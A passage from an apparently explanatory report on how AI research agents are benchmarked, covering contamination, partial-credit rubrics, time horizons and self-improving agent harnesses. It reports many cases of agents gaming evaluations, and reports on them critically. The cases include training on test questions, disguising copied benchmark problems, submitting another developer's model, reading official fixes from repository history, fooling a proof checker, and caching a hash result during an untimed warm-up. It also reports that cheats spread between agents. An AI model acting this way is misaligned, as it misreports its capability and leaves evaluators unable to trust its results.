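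One possible remedy is to show the agent more of the relevant tests. Adding tests of combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap on the C compiler by 25 points. Better tests seem to help when the agent could already do the work but lacked feedback.

### Cheating on a research task

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training, the further training on examples and feedback that AI companies use to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours on a single powerful chip to raise the score of one of four small raw models on one of seven benchmarks as far as it could. The rules banned training on the test questions and handing in a different model. A language model judge read the code from each run, and any run it caught breaking these rules got the raw model's score.

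Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 23.2%. The raw models averaged 7.5%, and the versions that their makers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. Opus 4.6 also cheated most often. The judge flagged contamination 23 times across five agents, and 12 of those flags were for Opus 4.6, in 84 runs. Eight of the 12 involved HumanEval, a set of programming problems that Opus 4.6 attempted in only 12 runs. If each flag marks a different run, Opus 4.6 cheated in two-thirds of its HumanEval runs.

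The methods ranged from crude to careful. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, repeated ten times, and wrote in a comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into data it passed off as synthetic, and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model instead of one it had trained itself.

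Some violations may have been mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test questions of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark whose public copy stores those questions in a section labelled "train". The agent also used a paid OpenAI service to generate training data, hours after noting that the rules forbade it. By then the rule had probably dropped out of its context window.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and was never flagged. The judge can also miss violations or flag ones that didn't happen, and every model in the study dates from early 2026 or before. Still, the penalty removes the benefit of any cheating the judge caught, such as training a model on the answers, which would otherwise have looked like research success. These averages are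 therefore more trustworthy than most benchmark scores.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and compares each result with a score on held-out data, which gives an idea of how much cheating can inflate scores. In the 135 runs on accuracy-scored tasks that a judge labelled as reward hacking, the median accuracy was 25 points lower on the held-out data. The judge could see the held-out scores when labelling the runs, so the link between cheating and large gaps partly results from the labelling itself.

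### How cheating spreads between agents

Research systems often run many agents that can read one another's work, so an exploit found by one agent can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass every test only by breaking the rules.

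Most of the experiments used agents running an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted each piece. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheating code went on to cheat. However the cheat is labeled, the record still shows an agent a method that works. The label can still reduce copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

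Timing also mattered for warnings. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test while the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the record showed the cheat as accepted.

Agents could also carry the habit of cheating to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the habit seems to depend on what the agent can still see of the earlier work.

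Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% after a single accepted cheat, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these rankings may not hold in other settings. The faulty test also gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat because honest agents had no way to pass, which is seldom so clear-cut in real research tasks.

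Agents have also tricked a working grader in a research system. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes Google DeepMind agents that were proving mathematical statements. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a statement to make it trivially true, and the checker accepted the result. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fake ones. Soon the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

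### How answers get into training data

An agent doesn't need an exploit if its model was trained on the answer. AI companies train models on huge amounts of public text and code, and many research benchmarks are built from the same sources. The best entrants in the Kaggle competitions used in MLE-bench often publish their code and explain their methods. Programmers who fix a bug in an open-source project usually leave a public description of the problem, the fix and a release note. A benchmark maker can turn this material into a task, and a company can train on it without knowing that the task exists.

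Models can also remember answers from research papers. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 tasks taken from machine-learning papers and compares agents with the best published results, which date from 2020 to 2025. It warns that models often memorise benchmark solutions and describes its own tasks as uncontaminated. The agents get no starting code, but a newer model may have learned the winning method from the paper that reported it.

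Removing the original benchmark from the training data isn't enough, because people copy and adapt its problems. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 trained on a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval. A company that collects data on a much larger scale can easily do the same by accident.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks drawn from bug fixes and other changes to 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to pass tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed the faulty ones.

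In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many tests reject correct solutions, and models have memorized the answers.

Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, unless it could guess or remember what the faulty tests required. The best score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for a real improvement to show.

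Some models could evidently remember answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months.

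OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks to try to draw out the answers. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one bug, including a condition that wasn't in the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited the details of another problem and its fix from the task's ID number. This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the solutions. It doesn't show how much memory raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but no rates.

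Scores can also understate what a model can do when the tests reject correct work or the model ends its attempt early, as Opus 4.8 did in Anthropic's speed-up test.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and closer to real work. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one review, and software engineers found 249 in another.

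The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the 200 broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete work could pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks that had overly strict tests or missing or misleading instructions. Lucky guesses or remembered answers could explain some of those passes.

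A third possibility is that the agent looked up the answer. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a finding by Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE. Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro gave agents each project's full history of changes, including the official fix, and that Claude had been reading it. According to a talk reported by AI Engineer, which runs an industry conference, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the fix from the history in 25% of the trials examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%. Gemini models tried in about 1%, and the speaker saw no such attempts by GPT models. Nobody has said how many of these attempts succeeded.

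Looking up the fix during a test is reward hacking. It is much easier to prevent than contamination, because evaluators can remove the fix from the test environment but can't delete what a model has memorised. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch deletes all changes made after the problem was reported and cuts off network access.

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now uses DeepSWE instead of SWE-bench Pro in its rankings. DeepSWE has 113 problems in five programming languages, all vetted by human experts. With so few problems, luck affects scores more. For a model that solves 70% of the problems, the standard error is 4.3 points on DeepSWE, compared with 1.7 on the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI notes that each model runs the full set four times. This averages out luck between runs, but not luck in which problems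 the makers chose.

### Remedies for contamination

Testers can rule out memorised answers by using only tasks that appeared after a model's training data ends. This works only until companies train the next model on newer data. If testers then switch to fresh tasks, a higher score could mean a better model or easier tasks. Running the old models on the new tasks would settle which, as long as companies still offer those models. Even when the tasks are recent, an agent that can search the web may find the answers there.

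Private tasks can stay useful for longer. OpenAI gives the example of its own GDPval benchmark, for which experts write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the work. This process is expensive, so private tests tend to be small. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro by reading the instructions, tests and official fixes, which outsiders can't do with a secret benchmark. Unless testers can run a model on their own machines, they also have to send the private tasks to the company that made the model.

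The third approach is to alter tasks that the model may know, such as by changing the numbers, the names or one of the requirements. A large drop in the score suggests that the model was relying on memory, but the change could also have made the task harder. To tell which, the tester needs a comparison, such as the scores of people who have seen neither version. Small changes may not stop a model from using remembered answers. When Opus 4.6 disguised the HumanEval problems in its training data by renaming the functions, it kept the logic and the test cases, so a model trained on them could still learn the answers. Larger changes effectively create a new task, which can also end up in training data once someone publishes it.

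## How long research goals are divided into steps that can be scored

A research goal such as "find a better way to train this model" can occupy a team for months, and no script can mark the outcome right or wrong. Evaluators therefore divide such goals into steps they can score, then try to infer from the scores how an agent would do on the whole goal.

### The six phases of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the tasks that make up research at a leading AI company. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a US database that splits about 1,000 jobs into tasks and that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's own entry for computer scientists is too broad because one of its tasks, analysing problems and developing computer solutions, could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch's list has more than 60 narrower tasks in six phases. Epoch split a task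 further whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times.

The table applies the phases to the goal of finding a better way to train a model. The idea being tested is to show the model easy text before hard text.

| Phase | Example step | Automatic check | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Work on the order of the training data, not the model's architecture | None at the time | Is this the best use of people and computing power? |
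| Design | Define "easy" text and plan a comparison | The plan fits the computing budget | Could the comparison tell a real effect from luck? |
| Build | Write the code that sorts the text | The code runs and passes its tests | Does the sorting match the idea? |
| Run | Train with and without sorting | The run finishes and the error falls | Is an odd-looking run worth continuing? |
| Analyze | Compare the two models | Held-out scores and their margins of error | Why did it work, and would it work on a larger model? |
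| Communicate | Report to the team | The numbers match the logs | Does the report mention the right doubts? |

Building and running experiments are the steps with the most automatic checks. There are almost none for choosing a problem, because a poor choice may look fine until the money has been spent.

Epoch also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. Epoch assigned these ratings itself and calls them subjective. It also warns that AI systems may not need to do some human tasks, such as writing a memo, and may make progress in ways that don't resemble today's research at all. The list would not cover that progress.

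OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch's phases to sort the text that coding agents wrote for the company's researchers. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. A decision takes few words, so planning's share of the text would be small even if the agents' advice mattered a great deal. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities.

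### Weighted rubrics

A rubric is a marking scheme that gives credit for parts of a task. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used rubrics in *PaperBench* to test whether agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. They wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the whole paper, branches into its main contributions, and ends in leaves, each of which is one requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total.

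A judge scores each leaf 1 or 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the leaves or smaller branches below it. A leaf can test whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's. The evaluators run the agent's code on a fresh machine before scoring it, so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

The weights can change the score substantially. Suppose a paper has a main experiment with a weight of 3 and a side experiment with a weight of 1. For each experiment, the rubric gives a quarter of the marks for the code, a quarter for running it and half for matching the published result. An agent that writes and runs everything but matches only the side result gets 50% on the main experiment and 100% on the side one. Its total is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4, or 62.5%. With equal weights, the same work would score 75%, although in both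 cases the agent hasn't reproduced the paper's main finding.

Early in 2025 the best agent in the main test, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, but models have improved so much since then that the figure is only of historical interest. Results from a cheaper version of the benchmark, which marks only the code, are of more lasting interest. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same harness. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.48, so the code score accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score, and code that looked right to the judge was a poor guide to whether the experiment would work.

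An expert took tens of hours to mark one attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which cost about $66 per attempt. Its marks matched those of human markers on 83% of the requirements.

Later in the benchmark's line, *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. Agents have to use each field's own simulation software and reproduce one key experiment. The score is

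*R* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the score on requirement *i*, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The researchers report the average of *R*, which they call the partial score, and the number of tasks on which *R* exceeds 0.9, which they count as full reproductions. They also average the requirements separately for modelling (setting up the right experiment), execution (running it) and validation (showing that the results support the paper's claim). Six of the ten models scored as follows:

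| Model | Partial score | Full reproductions, of 93 | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 7 | 51.1% | 51.9% | 37.1% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

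Fable 5.1 refused about 12% of the tasks, and Opus 5 did those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol judged every model, including itself, so small differences between its score and the others' are somewhat suspect.

A model can complete most of the steps and still rarely reproduce a paper in full. Of the 930 attempts by all ten models, 304 scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those fully reproduced the paper. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 fully reproduced the same number of papers even though their partial scores differed by almost 12 points.

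Huang (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！*, describes how one of these attempts failed. GPT-6 Astra had to simulate eight small antennas inside a phone. It ran two simulations in under three hours, both reached a stable answer, and some of the results passed. But Astra had written one key dimension into its settings file without building it into the simulated antenna, and the design failed the main performance checks.

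### Scoring how an agent works

Besides using a rubric to score what an agent submits, some evaluators score how it got there, using the record of its edits and results. *FML-bench* measures each run in twelve such ways, including how soon the agent first beats the starting code, how far its code moves from that code, how many different kinds of solution it tries and how much it spends. All six agents in the study used GPT-5.4, so any differences came from their search strategies. Each agent ran three times on each of 18 tasks, with 100 attempts to improve the code in each run.

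Agents did better on the final test if they improved early, moved far from the starting code and kept working in a few consistent directions. The variety of their solutions, the text they generated and the time they took had no clear link with success. The link with early improvement is nearly automatic, because the study measures early progress partly by averaging the best validation score so far over the whole run, and an agent that ends with a high score will usually have a high average too.

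The measures were more useful for explaining why two very different agents scored almost the same. Autoresearch, which keeps any edit that raises the score, improved test results by an average of 0.192, where 1 is the distance from the worst possible score to the best. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of ideas, improved them by 0.193. Autoresearch did well on tasks where many small edits helped and got stuck on tasks where few did. The researchers then built an agent that starts like Autoresearch but explores more widely once it stops improving, and this agent outscored both. They based its design on patterns in the same benchmark, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

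Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, scored seven models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up software and improving small AI models. Each task allowed 2 to 12 hours, and each model tried it three times. A score near 0 means little improvement on the starting code, and a score near 1 means about as good as an expert's solution. Besides this final score, the researchers calculated three process scores:

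- Solution framing measures how high the agent's best result rises and how early it gets there.
- Execution measures how reliably the agent's changes run and give correct output.
- Feedback control measures whether the agent keeps its best result and recovers after a change makes things worse.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average final score, 0.739. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.652. These two both scored 0.555 on framing, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 to 0.889) and Gemini scored higher on feedback control (0.920 to 0.858).

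That last comparison is misleading. Gemini produced only about 2.5 scored versions per run, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.5, so it had fewer chances to make its code worse. When its score did fall, it recovered much less well than GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues point this out. The label "solution framing" can also be misleading, because the score depends on measured results, so a good idea with a bug in it will look like a bad idea.

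Each model ran each task three times. The best and worst models were 0.237 apart on average score but only 0.122 apart on the best of three runs, so the weaker models could often find a good solution but not reliably.

Models with high process scores also rarely produced original work. Every model scored at least 0.88 on execution, but the researchers judged only 3 of the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, to be novel. Most combined or adapted known techniques. Good engineers often do the same, but none of the three process scores would have shown that the models were doing it.

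### Composite indices

OpenAI combines results from several kinds of research task into one number, which it calls its recursive self-improvement index. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up GPU kernels, adjusting training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reports in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) that GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%.

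Huxiu adds that OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula, so outsiders can't tell what the 16.2-point rise means. If the index had four equally weighted parts, the rise could come from a gain of about 16 points in every part or from a gain of about 65 points in kernel speed alone. The first would suggest broad progress, while the second might mean very little for a lab with other bottlenecks.

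The index is useful mainly for comparing OpenAI's models with each other, provided the company keeps the tasks and weights fixed. It doesn't measure what share of AI research a model can do or how close OpenAI is to a self-improving system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Choosing the next step

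Deciding what to try next is hard to score because nobody knows how the other options would have turned out. Anthropic partly addressed this problem using records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, such as following a wrong explanation for a training run that kept crashing. It gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked them to propose the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice.

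Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the person 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so, as the company says, neither figure means that Claude had better judgement than they did. Anthropic also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' ideas were rated better only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring ideas from Claude.

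The models' overall win rate would depend on how common detours are. If detours made up one moment in ten, a model that won 64% of those moments and 20% of the rest would win about 24% overall. It would win more than half only if detours made up over two-thirds of all moments. These figures are rough because the two sets leave out moments when the person's move was neither bad nor strong.

The judge also had to estimate what would have happened if the researcher had followed the model's suggestion, because it saw only the outcome of the researcher's own choice. A fairer test would pick moments at random, have people and models choose without seeing each other's answers, and then carry out both choices. This would take far more resources, but it would compare actual outcomes instead of relying on a judgement of plausibility.

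### Why good steps can make a failed project

Suppose a project has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The project succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right will complete a 100-step project only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish about 0.6% of the time. To finish half the time, it needs about 99.3% per step.

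This formula is a reason not to add up partial scores, but it describes real research badly because researchers notice and fix mistakes. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its failed steps, the chance of getting past each step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* at 99% and *r* at 90%, that chance is 99.9%, and the 100-step project succeeds 90% of the time. With *p* at 95% and the same *r*, the project still succeeds 61% of the time.

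An agent can repair only the errors it notices, though. A crash is easy to notice, but Astra's antenna simulation ran without crashing despite a missing dimension. So *r* is probably high for building and running and much lower for analysis, where a wrong conclusion produces no error message. OpenAI reports that, in its own work, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

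Failures also tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. If an agent gets every step right in half of its projects but only 98% of steps right in the other half, its average is still 99%. But it completes 57% of 100-step projects, compared with 37% if its accuracy were 99% in every project. Retrying helps less when failures cluster, because an agent that failed because it didn't understand the problem will probably fail again.

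In the PaperBenchX results, successes clustered on the same tasks across models. The ten models produced 80 full reproductions in 930 attempts across 93 tasks. If those successes had been spread at random, about 38 tasks would have had none, but 71 had none. Running more models on those 71 tasks would add few successes if the models all lack the same skill.

Steps also have no natural size. An evaluator could count "write the training code" as one step or fifty, and the success rate per step, *p*, would change with the number of steps, *n*. A 99% success rate per step therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies the steps.

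### Time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, rather than by the number of steps. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

To estimate it, METR first finds out how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It runs the model on the same tasks and records which ones it completes. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

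chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human time, and a model may finish a 16-hour task in much less.

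A 50% horizon can make a model seem more reliable than it is. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, as the compounding formula implies, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real models may recover from errors better than the formula implies, but a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised still needs the 99% figure.

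According to Anthropic's summary of METR's results, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR said only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

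By June 2026 the method's results could depend heavily on how METR counted a model's attempts to cheat. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

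The interval is so wide because METR has few very long tasks, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of them. A model has to fail fairly often before anyone can estimate the task length at which it fails half the time. Longer tasks would help, but each one requires paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on it.

Making the tasks longer wouldn't make them more representative of real work. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, where there is no clear measure of success. Both might take a person a week, but METR's tasks look much more like the first. The rising time horizon is strong evidence that models can do longer pieces of well-defined technical work, but much weaker evidence that they can do work in which people disagree on what counts as success.

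### How much faster the whole becomes

Even if agents become reliable at most steps, Amdahl's law limits the gain for the whole project. If 80% of the work becomes 10 times faster, the project takes 28% of its original time (0.2 + 0.08), which makes it about 3.6 times faster. The remaining 20% of the work then takes up 71% of the time.

Making the agents 100 times faster instead of 10 would raise the overall speedup to only 4.8. Having them do 90% of the work instead of 80%, at the original tenfold speed, would raise it to 5.3. So once agents are fast, automating another kind of step speeds up the project more than making the agents even faster. If people spent a tenth of the project's original time on extra review of the agents' work, the speedup in the first example would fall from 3.6 to 2.6.

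The 80% in this example has to be a share of time, and a list of tasks doesn't show how long each one takes. Agents could automate 50 of Epoch's 60 or so tasks and save little time if the other ten took most of the week. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 said that coming up with hypotheses was quick and implementing them took most of the time. If so, automating code and experiments would save a lot of time at first. Researchers would then spend a larger share of their time choosing and interpreting experiments, or waiting for computers. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

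Amdahl's law also applies only to a fixed project. With cheap agents, a lab might run twenty experiments where it used to run two, and the law doesn't measure the benefit if the one that works is among the extra eighteen.

### Sub-tasks completed and baselines beaten

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, compared partial completion with research success. They took five papers that had won recognition at major conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods the paper had improved on. An agent had up to 24 hours to invent a method that beat the older ones.

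An agent running GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, but it beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs (6.7%). In that run it also beat the paper's own method. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had a similar gap between what they could do occasionally and what they did reliably.

The two percentages measure different things. A sub-task counts as complete when the agent produces a valid result for it, even if the result is poor. Most sub-tasks also apply the same method to another dataset, so they aren't steps towards a discovery. An agent with a mediocre idea could complete all of them by running it on every dataset. With one success in 15, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%.

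These models are now old, and a newer comparison, *When AI Designs AI* (2026), gave 12 agent set-ups the same six problems and compared their methods with the best human ones. The agents matched or beat the human result in 10 of the 72 cases, or 14%. Success still depended heavily on the problem. Eight of the ten cases were on GoEmotions, which involves recognising emotions in text, and no agent succeeded on three of the six problems. The tasks differ from ResearchGym's, so the rise from 7% to 14% doesn't measure progress.

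### Whether to trust the parts

The best argument for scoring parts is that whole-project scores miss progress on projects that models can't yet finish. If PaperBenchX had counted only full reproductions, all ten models would have scored zero on 71 of its tasks, and a better model could have made real progress on those tasks without changing the total. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tested 15 models on 77 long computing tasks, found that partial credit often rose steadily during runs that never passed.

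Gains in partial credit could be an early sign of success, or they could mean that partial credit is too generous. One can test this by checking whether models that gain partial credit later complete more whole tasks. Partial credit and whole-task completion mostly rise together across the ten models in PaperBenchX, though the tie between Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 shows how loosely they can be related.

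Scores for parts can also help identify a remedy. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest on feedback control among the seven models Li and colleagues tested. They had each model write down lessons from one task and use them on others. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking its work and restoring earlier versions. It scored zero in 13 of 57 runs without the lessons and in none with them. Its average score rose by 0.093, the largest gain of any model.

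The steps these benchmarks leave out are a more serious problem than any error in their scores. PaperBench and PaperBenchX give the agent a research question and an idea already shown to work. ResearchGym leaves the idea to the agent but still supplies the question and the measure of success. An agent could get full marks on all three, however the steps are weighted, and still be hopeless at the first of Epoch's phases.

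Arbitrary weights are easier to deal with, at least when evaluators publish them, because anyone can recalculate the scores with different weights and see whether the ranking changes. Starace and colleagues weighted requirements by importance rather than difficulty, which is sensible for judging a reproduction. But a model can then gain many points from easy requirements, so a 10-point rise may reflect much less progress at one end of the scale than at the other.

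Agents may also learn to satisfy the steps without serving the goal. PaperBench hides its rubric to prevent this, which works as long as agents can't infer what earns points. In Li and colleagues' lesson-writing experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew a lesson from one task and called it "semantic mocking". On a later task, it had to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns a file into a short code. It computed the answer during the untimed warm-up, stored it and returned it when timing began. Its best score rose by 0.620 even though the calculation was no faster.

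## Whether self-improving research agents get better on tasks they were not selected on

A change to an agent's own code affects all its later tasks, unlike a trick it finds on one task, which helps or harms only the later tasks where it applies. Several groups now have one agent rewrite another's harness, test each new version on a set of tasks and keep the versions that score higher. The best score on those tasks cannot fall, because the procedure discards every version that scores lower, so a held-out test is needed to show whether the agent got better at research.

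### The two loops of AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI ran this procedure on research tasks with a system called AIDE². In its inner loop, a research agent improves working code against a score it can see until it has spent a fixed dollar budget on model use and computing. The agent then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data.

In the outer loop, a second agent edits the first agent's code. It can change how the research agent decides what to try next, what it remembers and how it picks the solution to hand in. The system runs each new version on every task and gives it a grade:

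*g(a)* = (1/*T*) Σ *rₜ(xₜ)*

Here *a* is the version of the agent, *T* is the number of tasks, *xₜ* is the solution it submits for task *t*, and *rₜ(xₜ)* is the private score of that solution, averaged over several runs. If the new version's grade beats the best so far, the outer agent edits that version next.

The three kinds of task were training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Every version had the same budget, so none could win by using more resources. The private scores protected against versions that only fitted the visible ones. This mattered because about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the visible scores.

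The outer agent was Weco's own product, a research agent that its staff had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the agents it edited ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent stayed the same throughout the main run, so the improved agents never took over the job of improving other agents. The main run was therefore an automated search for a better agent, and only a later experiment tested recursive self-improvement.

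Over the eight days of the main run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The research agent never saw the private data, but the outer loop used the private scores to choose among about a hundred versions. The winner's 0.778 is therefore not a held-out score and includes some luck. The seven accepted rewrites added an average of about 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so a few of the seven may have done nothing useful.

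### Results on four other benchmarks

The researchers then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. ALE-Bench consists of long optimisation problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, and is scored as a contest rating. The MLE-bench score is the average percentile among human entrants, from 0 to 1. FML-bench measures improvement on machine-learning research code. In WeatherBench 2, the agent edits the core of a physics-based weather model, and the score is the gain in forecast skill over the unedited model. The table gives each average with one standard error.

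| Agent | ALE-Bench (10 tasks) | MLE-bench (22 tasks) | FML-bench (18 tasks) | WeatherBench 2 (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
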